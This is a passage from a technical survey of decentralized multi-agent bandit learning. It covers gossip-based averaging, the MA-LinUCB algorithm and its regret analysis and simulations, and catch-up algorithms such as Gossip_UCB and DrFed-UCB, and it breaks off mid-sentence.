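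Information crosses only one link per round, so no method can give every agent the exact average of arbitrary values in fewer rounds than the longest distance between two agents. In the table, accelerated gossip comes within about a factor of two of that limit. A better averaging scheme would therefore gain little on these networks, although better links would help a great deal.

Plain gossip can be ahead of accelerated gossip in the early rounds. Berthier, Bach and Gaillard (2018) found this in *Accelerated Gossip in Networks of Given Dimension using Jacobi Polynomial Iterations* when they compared the methods on grids and random networks. Plain gossip removes differences between close neighbours almost immediately and is slow only to remove differences across the whole network. The Chebyshev polynomial treats all patterns of difference alike, and after 10 rounds on the 50-agent cycle it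 guarantees only that none exceeds 63% of its original size. Berthier and colleagues argue that the early rounds matter most because the data in most applications are too noisy for high precision to matter.

That argument is weaker for bandits. Noise in the rewards averages out over many rounds, but a fixed averaging error may not, so the agents have to keep reducing their tolerance. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) sets the tolerance ε to 1/s in the s-th block of averaging. On the 50-agent cycle, this takes 45 rounds in the first block, 90 in the hundredth and 135 in the ten-thousandth. The agents then have to include the remaining error in their confidence radius.

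Some algorithms use a constant coefficient instead of recomputing a_r. Qiu and colleagues update x to (1 + κ)Wx − κx_previous with κ = 1/(1 + √(1 − λ₂²)), which is about 0.91 on the 50-agent cycle. The number of rounds again grows like 1/√ρ. They run the update in blocks, and each block averages the data from the previous one.

### Tracking an average that keeps changing

So far the agents have averaged fixed numbers, but a learning agent revises its local estimate of an arm after every pull. Restarting gossip from the latest estimates each time would rarely give the network time to agree before the next change. In *Tutorial on Dynamic Average Consensus*, Kia, Van Scoy and colleagues (2018) simulated six agents on a ring that measured a changing signal. Agents that restarted at every measurement stayed well off the average, while agents that carried their previous numbers forward eventually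 followed it closely.

The second method is running-average tracking. Liu and colleagues use it in their algorithm for networks with random links. Agent i keeps a number z_i for each arm, sets it equal to its local estimate at the start, and then updates it in every round:

z_i ← Σ_j W_ij z_j + (new local estimate − old local estimate).

Summing both sides over all agents shows why this works. The columns of W sum to one, so the gossip term leaves the total of the z_i unchanged, and the bracket adds the change in the total of the local estimates. The two totals were equal at the start, so they stay equal, and gossip only needs to spread the total evenly across the agents.

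Suppose the four influencers have agreed on 0.45 when new reactions raise agent 4's local estimate from 0 to 0.4, which raises the true average to 0.55. Agent 4 adds the change of 0.4 to the 0.45 it holds and gets 0.85, so the network total is 2.2, or four times 0.55. One more round of gossip gives 0.45, 0.45, 0.583 and 0.717, and further rounds converge to 0.55. If agent 4 had instead replaced its 0.45 with its new estimate of 0.4, the total would have been 1.75 and the network would have converged to 0.4375, a lower value than before even though the true average had risen.

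Tracking always lags. If the local estimates keep drifting apart by some amount per round, the lag can reach about that amount divided by ρ. On the 50-agent cycle, 1/ρ is about 190, so a steady drift of 0.001 per round can leave an error of 0.19. Kia and colleagues prove a similar bound in continuous time and show that changes common to all agents cause no lag. Bandit estimates change less as pulls accumulate, because the n-th pull of an arm with rewards between 0 and 1 changes the agent's average by at most 1/n. The lag therefore fades as long as the agents keep pulling the arm.

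The average that agents compute depends on which quantities they track. In *Decentralized Cooperative Stochastic Bandits*, agents gossip the sum of rewards and the number of pulls separately, then divide the first by the second. This pools all samples, which is ideal when every agent faces the same expected rewards. When expected rewards differ, it gives more weight to agents that pull the arm more often. For example, one agent might pull an arm 90 times with an average reward of 0.9, while another pulls it 10 times with an average reward of 0.1. The pooled estimate is then about 0.82, but the average that defines the shared objective is 0.5. Tracking each agent's own average reward, as Liu and colleagues do, gives both agents equal weight however often each has pulled the arm.

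Tracking can give the wrong average after an agent leaves for good. If agent 4 drops out after everyone has agreed on 0.45, the other three have local estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.6. But each still holds 0.45, and because gossip preserves their total of 1.35, they stay 0.15 too low until they restart. *Robust DAC for a Network of Agents with Time-varying Reference Signals* (Gudeta, Karimoddini and Davoodi, 2022) presents continuous-time tracking methods that remain correct when agents join or leave.

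### Links that appear at random

In a wireless network, a link may work in one round and fail in the next. If the agents kept using a fixed W, a missing message would break the row and column conditions. Liu and colleagues therefore form a new matrix in each round from the links that are active:

W_t = I − Lap(G_t)/N.

Here I is the identity matrix and G_t is the network of active links. Its Laplacian, Lap(G_t), has each agent's number of active links on the diagonal, −1 for each pair with an active link, and 0 elsewhere. Each agent adds to its number 1/N of the difference between each active neighbour's number and its own. If only the middle link of the line works in the first round, agents 2 and 3 move from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.525 and 0.375, and the others keep their numbers. Agent 3 gains what agent 2 loses, and the same is true across every active link, so W_t is doubly stochastic whichever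 links are active. An agent has at most N − 1 neighbours, so the weight it gives its own number is at least 1/N.

If each link of the connected base graph works with probability p, one round multiplies the slowest-decaying pattern of disagreement by 1 − pa/N in expectation, where N is the number of agents and a is the algebraic connectivity, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the base graph's Laplacian. The algebraic connectivity is N for a complete graph and close to zero for a graph with a severe bottleneck.

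The weight of 1/N suits a complete graph but is much smaller than necessary for a sparse one. On a cycle, no agent has more than two neighbours, so weights of 1/3 would also keep every W_t doubly stochastic. With 50 agents, using 1/50 instead of 1/3 makes mixing take about 17 times as long, even if no link ever fails. Liu and colleagues' confidence radius allows 2N log T/(pa) rounds for mixing. In their experiment with 16 agents, a complete base graph, p = 0.9 and 10,000 rounds, this comes to 21 rounds. For a 50-agent cycle whose links never fail, it would be about 58,400 rounds, several times the length of the experiment.

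The Chebyshev argument does not directly apply to random links, because it requires W, and therefore its patterns, to stay the same in every round. Martínez-Rubio and colleagues left networks that change over time to future work.

### What the agents must know in advance

For accelerated gossip, Afsharrad and colleagues assume that each agent knows its neighbours, the number of agents N and |λ₂|. Knowing |λ₂| is the most demanding requirement, because it depends on the entire network and no agent can compute it from its own links alone. A company that designs its own network can compute |λ₂| once and distribute it, but phones that connect as they move around have no one to do this for them.

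An overestimate of |λ₂| is safe because it only adds extra rounds, but an underestimate can make agents stop much too early. If agents on the 50-agent cycle believed that |λ₂| was 0.98, they would stop after 23 rounds, expecting every pattern to have shrunk to 2% of its original size, when the slowest would still be at 52%. Twenty-three rounds are also too few for a message to reach the far side of the cycle.

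Agents can estimate the number of agents, N, by gossip. In Martínez-Rubio and colleagues' procedure, every agent draws a random number and the network keeps only the smallest, u. The agent that drew u starts with that value and the others start with 0. Gossip brings every agent's value towards the average, u/N, and each agent divides u by its value to estimate N. But the agents still have to know in advance how long to gossip, which depends on the spectral gap.

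Agents can run the accelerated update knowing only an upper bound on N. Olshevsky proves that with his degree-based weights, |λ₂| is below 1 − 1/(71N²) on every connected network, so agents can safely use this value in the update. The number of rounds then grows only slightly faster than N. For 50 agents and ε = 1, it is 1,372, about 30 times what agents on the cycle need if they know |λ₂|. Olshevsky's own method also requires only an upper bound on N. He points out that such a bound is robust to failures, because a known initial number of agents stays within a factor of five of the current number unless more than 80% of them fail.

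Berthier and colleagues replace the spectral gap with the dimension of the network, which is 2 for agents spread over a plane and 3 for those spread through space. Their method reached moderately precise averages faster than plain or accelerated gossip, but accelerated gossip was faster when the agents needed very precise averages. For random links, Liu and colleagues assume that the agents know the algebraic connectivity of the base graph. The agents can estimate the link probability p to within a factor of two in a number of rounds proportional to log T.

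## How does learning work when all agents play one common action with linear rewards?

When all agents play the same action, the average of their rewards is a noisy measurement of that action's value to the network. The agents can compute the average by gossip, so they can estimate the global parameter μ much as a single learner would. Moradipari and colleagues built their algorithm, MA-LinUCB, on this idea.

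### What the averaged reward measures

Suppose every agent plays x, and agent i observes r_i = ⟨x, θ_i⟩ + ξ_i, where ξ_i is noise. The average reward is

(1/N) Σ r_i = ⟨x, μ⟩ + ζ, with ζ = (1/N) Σ ξ_i.

The agents' average expected reward has the same form as the reward in a single-learner linear bandit with unknown parameter μ. The differences between the agents cancel in the average, however large they are. For example, with θ₁ = (1, 0) and θ₂ = (0, 1), the action (0.6, 0.8) gives the agents expected rewards of 0.6 and 0.8. Their average, 0.7, equals the inner product of the action and μ = (0.5, 0.5).

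The cancellation works only if all agents play the same action. If agent 1 played (1, 0) and agent 2 played (0, 1), each agent's expected reward would be 1, and so would the average, although no common action on the unit disc gives this network an average expected reward above 0.707.

Averaging also reduces the noise. Moradipari and colleagues assume that each agent's noise is R-sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. If the agents' noise terms are independent, their average ζ is sub-Gaussian with constant R/√N, which is R/10 for 100 agents.

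The factor of 1/√N depends on the agents' noise being independent, which the paper does not list among its assumptions. The effect of a news story that moves every influencer's likes in the same direction would not average out. If the noise of every pair of agents had a correlation of 0.1, the average over 100 agents would have a standard deviation of 0.33R instead of 0.1R, and adding more agents would hardly reduce it.

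All N agents also have to contribute to the average, because a sample of agents can have a different average parameter from the full group, as with Shi and Shen's sampled clients. *Differentially Private Linear Bandits with Partial Distributed Feedback* (2022) studies the linear version of that problem, in which a learner can collect feedback from only some users in a very large population.

### One episode of the algorithm

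MA-LinUCB works in episodes. In episode s:

1. A coordinator picks one agent at random.
2. That agent searches its confidence region for μ and the set of actions for the pair with the highest product ⟨x, v⟩, where v is a vector in the region, and proposes x.
3. All agents play x, and each observes its own reward.
4. The agents average these rewards by accelerated gossip with a tolerance of 1/s, which takes q(s) = ⌈log(2Ns) / √(2 log(1/|λ₂|))⌉ rounds.
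5. Each agent adds the action and its estimate of the average reward to its data and updates its estimate of μ.

The update is regularised least squares. If x_k is the action in episode k and y_{k,i} is agent i's estimate of the average reward, the agent computes

V = νI + Σ x_k x_kᵀ and μ̂_i = V⁻¹ Σ x_k y_{k,i},

where both sums run over the episodes so far. The matrix V records how thoroughly the network has explored each direction. The confidence region contains every vector v with ‖v − μ̂_i‖_V ≤ β, where ‖u‖_V = √(uᵀVu). It is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions that the network has explored and wide in the others. Choosing the best pair in step 2 amounts to choosing the action with the highest score

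⟨x, μ̂_i⟩ + β‖x‖_{V⁻¹},

which is the linear version of the UCB rule.

For example, suppose the two agents above have played (1, 0) nine times without noise, and that ν = 1 and β = 0.6. Then V has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, and the estimate of μ is (0.45, 0). The first entry is 0.45 rather than 0.5 because regularisation pulls estimates towards zero. The action (1, 0) scores 0.64, and the untested action (0, 1) scores 0.60, all of it from uncertainty. The diagonal action (0.707, 0.707) scores higher than both, at 0.76, so the agents would move towards it, and it happens to be the global optimum. Its mirror image, (0.707, −0.707), has the same score because the agents have no information yet about the second entry of μ.

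Since all agents play the same actions, they have the same matrix V and only need to gossip about the rewards. Each message therefore contains a single number, regardless of the number of features d. The messages are much larger in the algorithm for agents with identical rewards in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Linear Bandits with Safety Constraints* (Amani and Thrampoulidis, 2020). There each agent chooses its own action, so the agents have to pass on estimates of one another's actions as well as their rewards.

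The coordinator sends the chosen action to all agents in one round, which neighbour-to-neighbour messages could not do. It receives no rewards and performs no calculations. It chooses at random which agent proposes the action, but the regret proof does not depend on this randomness. Every agent's region contains μ with high probability, so the proof would also work if the same agent proposed every action.

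### The confidence radius

Moradipari and colleagues use the radius

β = (R/√N) √(d log((1 + sL²/ν)/δ)) + √ν S + L/√ν.

Here L is the greatest length of an action, S bounds the length of the parameters, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Each term covers one source of error in the estimate:

μ̂_i − μ = V⁻¹ (Σ x_k ζ_k + Σ x_k γ_{k,i} − νμ),

where ζ_k is the averaged noise and γ_{k,i} is agent i's gossip error in episode k.

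The term with R/√N covers the noise. Bounding the noise takes care because the agents choose their actions based on earlier rewards, so the actions and the noise are not independent. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári say in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* that several earlier authors made mistakes by overlooking this dependence. Their bound accounts for it and holds for all rounds at once. For a single learner, it gives a radius of R√(d log((1 + tL²/ν)/δ)) + √ν S after t rounds. MA-LinUCB uses this formula with R/√N in place of R and episodes in place of rounds, and adds L/√ν for the gossip error.

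The term √ν S accounts for the bias towards zero caused by regularisation. It appears because the V⁻¹-norm of νμ is at most ν‖μ‖/√ν = √ν‖μ‖.

The 2022 paper states the region's guarantee for each agent separately. In their 2025 paper on a safe version of the algorithm, Afsharrad and colleagues replace δ with δ/(2N) so that the guarantee holds for all N agents at once. This makes the radius slightly larger than necessary, because the noise sum Σ x_k ζ_k is the same for every agent, so the noise bound holds either for all of them or for none. Only the gossip errors differ between agents, and these have a fixed bound.

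### The regret theorem

The first of the proof's three main steps uses optimism. If μ lies in the confidence region, the agent could have chosen the pair (x*, μ), so the pair (x, v) it does choose satisfies ⟨x, v⟩ ≥ ⟨x*, μ⟩. The network's loss in that round is therefore at most ⟨x, v − μ⟩. Both v and μ lie within β of the centre of the region, so the loss is at most 2β‖x‖_{V⁻¹}.

The next step shows that the agents cannot keep playing uncertain actions. Playing x multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + ‖x‖²_{V⁻¹}, so an action with high uncertainty makes the determinant grow fast. After M episodes, however, the determinant has grown by at most a factor of (1 + ML²/(dν))^d. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, use this to show that the squared uncertainties add up to at most 2d log(1 + ML²/(dν)), provided that ν is at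 least 1 and at least L². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the losses over M episodes, counting one round per episode, then add up to at most

2β √(2dM log(1 + ML²/(dν))).

Finally, the proof accounts for the gossip rounds. An episode takes 1 + q(s) rounds, so there are at most about T′ = T/(1 + q(1)) episodes in T rounds. Moradipari and colleagues' theorem bounds R(T), with probability at least 1 − δ, by

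4β √(2dT′ log(1 + T′L²/(dν))) × (1 + Q) + Q, with Q = log(2NT) / √(2 log(1/|λ₂|)).

Ignoring logarithms, the paper's summary gives regret of order d√T / √(N log(1/|λ₂|)). Its claims about how much a slow network hurts and how much adding agents helps both need correction.

### What the agents do while they gossip

The theorem also depends on what the agents do during gossip. According to the 2022 paper, they play no action and receive no reward. The regret would then be linear in T, which the paper does not mention. Every episode has one round of play and at least one round of gossip, so the network would earn nothing in at least half of all rounds. On the 50-agent cycle, where the first episode needs 45 gossip rounds, the agents would be idle about 98% of the time. If the best action earned 0.707 per round, they would lose at least 6,900 in reward over 10,000 rounds.

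The paper's proof sketch avoids this result by bounding the total loss during gossip by Q, roughly the length of the longest gossip phase. In 100,000 rounds, a 50-agent cycle goes through about 960 gossip phases, which take up 99% of the rounds in total.

The theorem makes sense if the agents repeat the episode's action while they gossip. The network then loses the same amount in each of the episode's 1 + q(s) rounds, which explains the factor 1 + Q in the bound. Repeating the action also keeps gossip from making regret linear, because the action improves as the agents learn. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Oftadeh and colleagues, 2024) and the 2025 paper both specify that the agents repeat the last action.

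### How much a slow network costs

The published summary makes the cost of a slow network look higher than the theorem does. If each episode takes about 1 + q rounds, there are about T/(1 + q) episodes. The loss then grows as

(1 + q) × √(T/(1 + q)) = √(T(1 + q)).

Longer episodes increase the regret from each mistake, but they also leave fewer episodes in which to make one. Since q is proportional to 1/√log(1/|λ₂|), regret scales as log(1/|λ₂|) to the power −1/4, up to logarithms in N and T. The summary gives a power of −1/2 because it omits the reduction in regret from having fewer episodes. The 2024 and 2025 papers also omit it, so none of the three states the better rate, although it follows directly from their theorems.

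On the 50-agent cycle, log(1/|λ₂|) is about 0.0053, so the network factor is 13.8 with the published summary's power of −1/2 and 3.7 with the corrected power of −1/4. Doubling the length of a large cycle cuts log(1/|λ₂|) to a quarter of its value, which doubles the published factor but raises the corrected one by only 41%. The network factor has the same power in the bound that Qiu and colleagues prove for adversarial linear rewards.

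For stochastic rewards, even the power −1/4 may be avoidable, because MA-LinUCB discards most of its data. The agents observe a reward in every round but use only the one from the first round of each episode, which on the 50-agent cycle amounts to fewer than one in a hundred.

Algorithms for agents with identical rewards use rounds more efficiently. In *Decentralized Cooperative Stochastic Bandits*, agents collect new rewards while they gossip about those from the previous stage, so the network adds only a term to the regret that does not grow with T. Amani and Thrampoulidis obtain a similar result for linear rewards. In their algorithm, gossip runs continuously and each reward enters the estimates S rounds late, where S here is the number of gossip rounds. They show that this delay matters for at most Sd log(1 + NT/(dν)) of the NT actions that the agents play. The network therefore adds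 a regret term of that order, which they call the "regret of delay", while the main term matches that of a central learner.

A similar saving seems possible with different rewards and a common action, though none of these papers analyses it. Agent i could keep the running sum Σ x_t r_{i,t} over all rounds, including those spent on gossip. The average of these sums over the agents is exactly the quantity that least squares uses to estimate μ. The agents could also gossip rarely. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that a single learner can keep playing the same action until the determinant of V has grown by a constant factor, and that this increases the main term of the regret by only a constant factor. Because the agents play a common action, they all know V and could start each gossip phase at the same moment without a signal.

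If they did so whenever the determinant doubled, they would gossip at most d log₂(1 + TL²/(dν)) times. With d = 5, L = ν = 1 and T = 100,000, this is at most 71 phases, compared with about 960 for MA-LinUCB on the cycle. Each phase would have to be somewhat longer because the sums are larger than single rewards, and each message would contain d numbers instead of one. But the regret from gossip would grow like a power of log T, so the √T term would no longer have a factor that depends on the network. The benefit would appear only over long horizons, since the added term can be large on a slow network.

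### Errors left over from early episodes

The proof of the confidence region also has a gap, which is easy to close. The 2022 paper states the region without proof, and the 2024 paper supplies one. That proof uses the same gossip error γ for every episode and sets γ = 1/s after s episodes, so the combined effect is at most s × (1/s) × L/√ν = L/√ν. But the agents computed their earlier averages with fewer gossip rounds, so the error in episode k can be as large as 1/k. After 100 episodes, the proof bounds the first episode's error by 0.01 when the correct bound is 1.

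The 2025 paper uses the correct bound of 1/k for each episode but keeps the term L/√ν, citing standard analysis. Adding up the errors one at a time does not justify that term, because the sum is (L/√ν)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/s), which grows like log s.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a better result than either paper. For any vector u with ‖u‖_V = 1,

Σ γ_k ⟨x_k, u⟩ ≤ √(Σ γ_k²) × √(Σ ⟨x_k, u⟩²).

The last factor is at most 1, because Σ ⟨x_k, u⟩² = uᵀ(V − νI)u, which is less than ‖u‖²_V. The largest value of the left-hand side over all such u is the effect of the gossip errors on the estimate, measured in the norm of V. It is therefore at most

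√(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π/√6 ≈ 1.283.

So the term L/√ν can be replaced by 1.29 for any L, ν and number of episodes. When ν is at least L², as the theorem requires, the published term is at most 1, slightly less than this argument supports. For small ν, the published term is larger than necessary. With L = 1 and ν = 0.1, as in the 2025 experiments, it is 3.16.

### Does regret fall as 1/√N?

All three papers state that regret falls as 1/√N, ignoring logarithms. This would follow if the whole confidence radius shrank at that rate, but only its noise term does. The terms √ν S and L/√ν do not contain N, so adding agents no longer reduces the bound once the noise term is small compared with them.

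In the 2025 experiments, the noise term is much smaller than the other two terms combined, even with a single agent. With R = 0.01, S = L = 1, ν = 0.1, d = 2 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives a noise term of 0.053 for one agent after 1,000 episodes, while the other two terms add up to 3.48. With 100 agents, the noise term drops to 0.005, but the whole radius falls by only 1.3%.

Setting ν = 1/N restores the 1/√N gain by reducing √ν S to S/√N. Least squares counts an average over N agents as one observation, although it is as informative as N separate ones. A fixed ν therefore has N times as much weight, relative to the data, as it would for a central learner that counted every reward separately, and the smaller ν removes this imbalance.

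This change would not improve the original radius, because L/√ν would grow to L√N. But the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the gossip errors does not depend on ν. If the error in episode k is at most 1/(k√N), the total effect of the errors is at most 1.29/√N. Every term of the radius then shrinks like 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors.

The existing gossip schedule comes close to this accuracy already. The papers bound the length of the vector of N rewards by N, which leads to an error of 1/s. If no reward exceeds B in size, that vector has a length of at most B√N, so the same number of gossip rounds guarantees an error of at most B/(s√N). To remove the factor B, the agents need only about log B / √(2 log(1/|λ₂|)) more rounds per episode. (Sub-Gaussian noise has no strict upper limit, but with high probability the largest reward grows only like the square root of a logarithm.)

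The table compares the two radii for R = S = L = 1, d = 5 and δ = 0.01 after 1,000 episodes. The last column assumes a gossip error of at most 1/(k√N) in episode k.

| Agents | Published radius with ν = 1 | Radius with ν = 1/N and smaller gossip errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.59 | 9.87 |
| 10 | 4.40 | 3.35 |
| 100 | 2.76 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 2.24 | 0.38 |

As the number of agents grows from one to 1,000, the published radius shrinks by a factor of 4.3, and it can never fall below 2. The rescaled radius shrinks by a factor of 26, close to the ideal √1000 ≈ 32. It falls short of the ideal because the logarithm in the noise term now contains N.

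A small ν breaks the theorem's condition that ν is at least 1 and at least L², so the regret proof needs a repair as well. Without that condition, ‖x‖²_{V⁻¹} can exceed 1, and the bound on the sum of squared uncertainties only holds if each is capped at 1. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove the capped version in their 2011 paper. The episodes in which the cap applies have to be counted separately. Each of them at least doubles the determinant of V, so there are at most (d/log 2) log(1 + ML²/(dν)) of them, and each costs at most 2 per round. The regret is then at most

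(1 + q(M)) × [2β√(2dMℓ) + (2d/log 2)ℓ], with ℓ = log(1 + ML²/(dν)).

With ν = 1/N, the first term in the brackets is proportional to √(M/N), up to logarithmic factors. The second does not shrink with N, but it grows only logarithmically in M. For noise with R near 1, the first term exceeds the second once the number of episodes exceeds roughly the number of agents. A small change to the algorithm can therefore achieve the claimed 1/√N gain, but only when there are many more episodes than agents. With fewer episodes, the agents spend much of their time exploring each of the d directions for the first time, and adding agents does not shorten that stage because they all play the same action.

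### What the simulations measure

Moradipari and colleagues tested how network size affects regret, using complete networks of 4, 16 and 64 agents and averaging over 100 runs. Actions had four features, each between −1 and 1, and the noise level was 0.1. Regret was lower in larger networks, as they expected from the theorem.

But in this test, regret would probably fall as the network grows even if the agents learned nothing. The paper draws the reward parameters from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1 in each feature. If it draws them independently for each agent, they tend to cancel, and the entries of μ have a standard deviation of 1/√N. The best action is worth the sum of their absolute values, which averages 1.60 for 4 agents, 0.80 for 16 and 0.40 for 64. A network that picked actions at random would lose this amount per round on average, so its regret would also halve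 each time N quadrupled. To show that larger networks learn faster, the experiment would have to keep μ at the same length or report regret as a share of the best action's value.

In the 2024 experiments, Afsharrad, Oftadeh and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the global reward parameter at (2.7, 0.6). They used complete networks of the same three sizes and added a limit on costs. They also raised the noise level from 0.05 to 0.5 to make the effect of averaging easier to see, and measured the total estimation error over time instead of regret. The error fell as the number of agents grew. This is better evidence that averaging improves the estimates, but it does not show how much the better estimates reduce regret.

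The 2025 paper reports the distance between the average of the agents' estimates and the true global parameter after 1,000 rounds on complete networks, and presents the results as a check of the 1/√N improvement. The prediction column below is the single-agent error divided by √N.

| Agents | Reported error | 1/√N prediction | Reported error divided by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00326 | 0.00326 | 1.0 |
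| 10 | 0.00106 | 0.00103 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.000554 | 0.000326 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.000517 | 0.000103 | 5.0 |

The 1/√N prediction is accurate up to ten agents. After that the error falls more slowly, and going from 100 to 1,000 agents reduces it by only 7%, compared with the predicted 68%. The figures look like the sum of two independent errors, one that falls as 1/√N and another that stays at about 0.0005. Combining them this way matches all four values to within 8%.

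Gossip probably does not cause the constant part, because it is exact on a complete network. Regularisation is a plausible cause. It shifts the estimate by νV⁻¹μ, and adding agents does not reduce this shift if μ stays the same. With ν = 0.1 and a global parameter of length 0.5, the shift would be 0.0005 in a direction where V has an eigenvalue of 100, which is realistic after 1,000 rounds.

This explanation is weaker for large networks, however, because the shift should shrink with the length of μ. The experiments draw each agent's parameter uniformly from the unit ball, so that length should typically fall from about 0.7 for one agent to 0.02 for 1,000. With 1,000 agents, regularisation could produce a shift of 0.0005 only in a direction that the network had barely explored. Repeating the experiment with a much smaller ν would show whether regularisation is responsible.

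Moradipari and colleagues also compared four networks of 50 agents: a complete network, a cycle, and networks in which every agent has four or eight neighbours. Regret was lowest on the complete network and fell as the spectral gap grew, which agrees with the direction of the effect in the theorem. All four networks have the same number of agents, so the changing length of μ does not distort the comparison. Over 100,000 rounds, the complete network completes about 50,000 episodes of two rounds each, while the cycle completes about 960 longer ones. With the same confidence radius, and ignoring logarithms, the regret bound for the cycle is about eight times as high.

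These simulations run a modified version of the algorithm. Finding the best pair of action and parameter is hard when the confidence region is an ellipsoid, because the product ⟨x, v⟩ has to be maximised over both at once. The usual remedy, which Amani and Thrampoulidis also use, is to replace the ellipsoid with a flat-faced region that has only 2d corners. The agent can then find the best action for each corner and choose the pair with the highest product. The new region's radius must be √d times as large to guarantee that it contains μ, so the regret bound grows by the same factor.

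## What changes when each agent chooses its own arm?

When all agents play the same arm in each round, they collect the same number of samples from it. When they choose separately, some can sample an arm less often than others, and the agent with the fewest samples then limits what the whole network can know about that arm.

With identical rewards, the agents can pool their samples, so it does not matter who pulls an arm. If σ is the standard deviation of a single reward and n_ik is the number of times agent i has pulled arm k, the variance of the pooled estimate is σ² / Σ_i n_ik. With different rewards, the agents have to estimate N separate means and average them, so the variance is

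(1/N²) Σ_i σ² / n_ik.

A small n_ik makes agent i's term large, and the other agents' samples cannot reduce it. The table shows the standard error for ten agents with σ = 0.5.

| Pulls by each of nine agents | Pulls by the tenth | Identical rewards | Different rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0053 | 0.0165 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.0002 | 0.0158 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.0052 | 0.0069 |

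When rewards differ, 90 more pulls by the tenth agent help far more than nine million more by the others.

An agent that drops an arm early therefore harms every agent. Suppose an arm is the network's best, ahead of a well-measured runner-up by 0.02, but the tenth agent stops pulling it after ten pulls. There is about a one in ten chance that the arm's estimated average stays below the runner-up's, however long the other nine agents keep sampling. All ten would then settle on the wrong arm. The same problem exists when each arm gives several kinds of reward at once. For that case, *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) bounds the sampling error using the smallest number of pulls by any agent.

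### Making agents catch up

Zhu and colleagues' algorithm, Gossip_UCB, handles unequal sampling by making agents catch up. Each agent tracks the network average of every arm by gossip and also keeps m_ik, its estimate of the largest number of times any agent has pulled arm k. In every round it raises m_ik to the highest value among its own count and its neighbours' estimates, so a new maximum spreads one link per round. If the agent's own count for some arm is more than N below m_ik, it pulls that arm, choosing at random if there are several. Otherwise it pulls the arm with the highest UCB score.

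With K arms, this rule guarantees that once an agent has pulled an arm (3K + 1)N times, no other agent has pulled it more than twice as often. For ten agents and five arms, the threshold is 160 pulls of that arm.

The network is fixed, and in each round only one pair of neighbours averages its reward estimates, although all neighbours share their counts. The confidence radius is

√(2N log t / n_ik) + 64/N¹⁷,

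where the last term is below one in a million for three or more agents. Each agent's regret is then at most about 8N log T / Δ_k per inferior arm, plus terms that do not grow with T. This is N times the UCB1 bound for a learner on its own, so the guarantee gets worse as agents join.

The factor of N comes from a loose step in the proof. An agent's estimate for an arm is a weighted sum of all the rewards the network has received from it. If every agent has pulled the arm n times, each reward should have weight 1/(Nn), but Zhu and colleagues only show that no weight exceeds 1/n. Their variance bound is therefore about N² times too large.

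The theorem's bound also includes a term for a minimum number of pulls, L, which depends on how fast gossip mixes. As defined in the paper, L is about 610 for a complete network of ten agents. For a cycle of 50 agents it is about 1.05 million, because only one of the 50 links is active in each round. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee on that cycle for horizons below a million rounds.

### Links that change over time

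Zhu and Liu (2021), in *Distributed Multi-Armed Bandits*, extend the method to links that change over time and may carry messages in only one direction. They require that, for some number l, every group of agents can receive information from the rest during any l consecutive rounds. The network can be disconnected in every round, as long as each agent's information reaches everyone within (N − 1)l rounds.

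All agents now average with their current neighbours in every round, and an agent has to catch up when it is K pulls behind instead of N. No agent needs to know N. The confidence radius is

(1 + b)√(3 log t / (|N_i| n_ik)) + 1/(2t),

where |N_i| is the number of agent i's neighbours, including itself, and b is any positive constant. The term 1/(2t) covers differences between the agents' means that gossip has not yet averaged out. These shrink exponentially, but at a rate the agents do not know, so Zhu and Liu use a term that shrinks more slowly and must eventually be larger.

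The leading term in agent i's regret is 12(1 + b)⁴ log T / (|N_i|Δ_k) per inferior arm. On a complete network this is of order log T / (NΔ_k), which is smaller than Gossip_UCB's leading term by a factor of about N². The gain comes from a sharper version of the loose step, in which no reward has a weight above (1 + b)/(Nn) after enough pulls. Agents that know N can use N in place of |N_i| and get the same leading term on any fixed connected network as on a complete one.

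However, the terms that do not grow with T are very large. For Zhu and Liu's first simulations, with 20 arms and three agents, the theorem's upper bound on each agent's pulls of each inferior arm is at least 8,898. Summed over the 19 inferior arms, the bound is far more pulls than an agent could make in the simulations' 10,000 rounds.

In practice the algorithm did much better than its bound suggests. Over 50 runs, its regret grew logarithmically, while the regret of agents running UCB1 without communicating looked linear. Zhu and Liu also tested six agents on a cycle whose links worked in every round, every tenth round or every thousandth round. Regret was slightly higher with the tenth-round schedule and clearly higher only with the thousandth-round schedule. The bound therefore greatly overstates how much intermittent links increase regret, and Zhu and Liu say its constants could be improved.

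One-way links remain difficult in practice because the weights must still form a doubly stochastic matrix, and the simple way of choosing them requires neighbours to communicate in both directions. Zhu and Liu leave a method without this requirement to future work.

### Random links and heavier tails

Xu and Klabjan study networks in which any two agents can communicate in a given round with probability p, independently of other pairs and rounds. Their algorithm, DrFed-UCB, starts with a burn-in during which every agent pulls the arms in rotation and records how often it hears from each other agent. Each agent then follows the UCB rule, again with a requirement to catch up when it is K pulls behind.

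Each agent stores the latest message from every other agent instead of relying only on the links that work in the current round. Once it has heard from all of them, it computes its new estimate of an arm by giving a weight of (N − 1)/N to the average of all agents' network estimates and 1/N to the average of their local means. With ten agents, the weights are 90% and 10%. This avoids the need for doubly stochastic weights, but each agent has to store separate values for every other agent, and every pair must be able to communicate directly at some point.

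Xu and Klabjan also allow sub-exponential rewards, for which extreme values are more likely than under a normal distribution, by adding a term proportional to log T / n_ik to the radius. But they assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every such reward is sub-Gaussian. As stated, the sub-exponential result therefore covers no reward distributions that the sub-Gaussian result could not.

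Regret grows as log T for fixed gaps, and Xu and Klabjan also prove a bound of order √T log T that holds for any gaps. Both require

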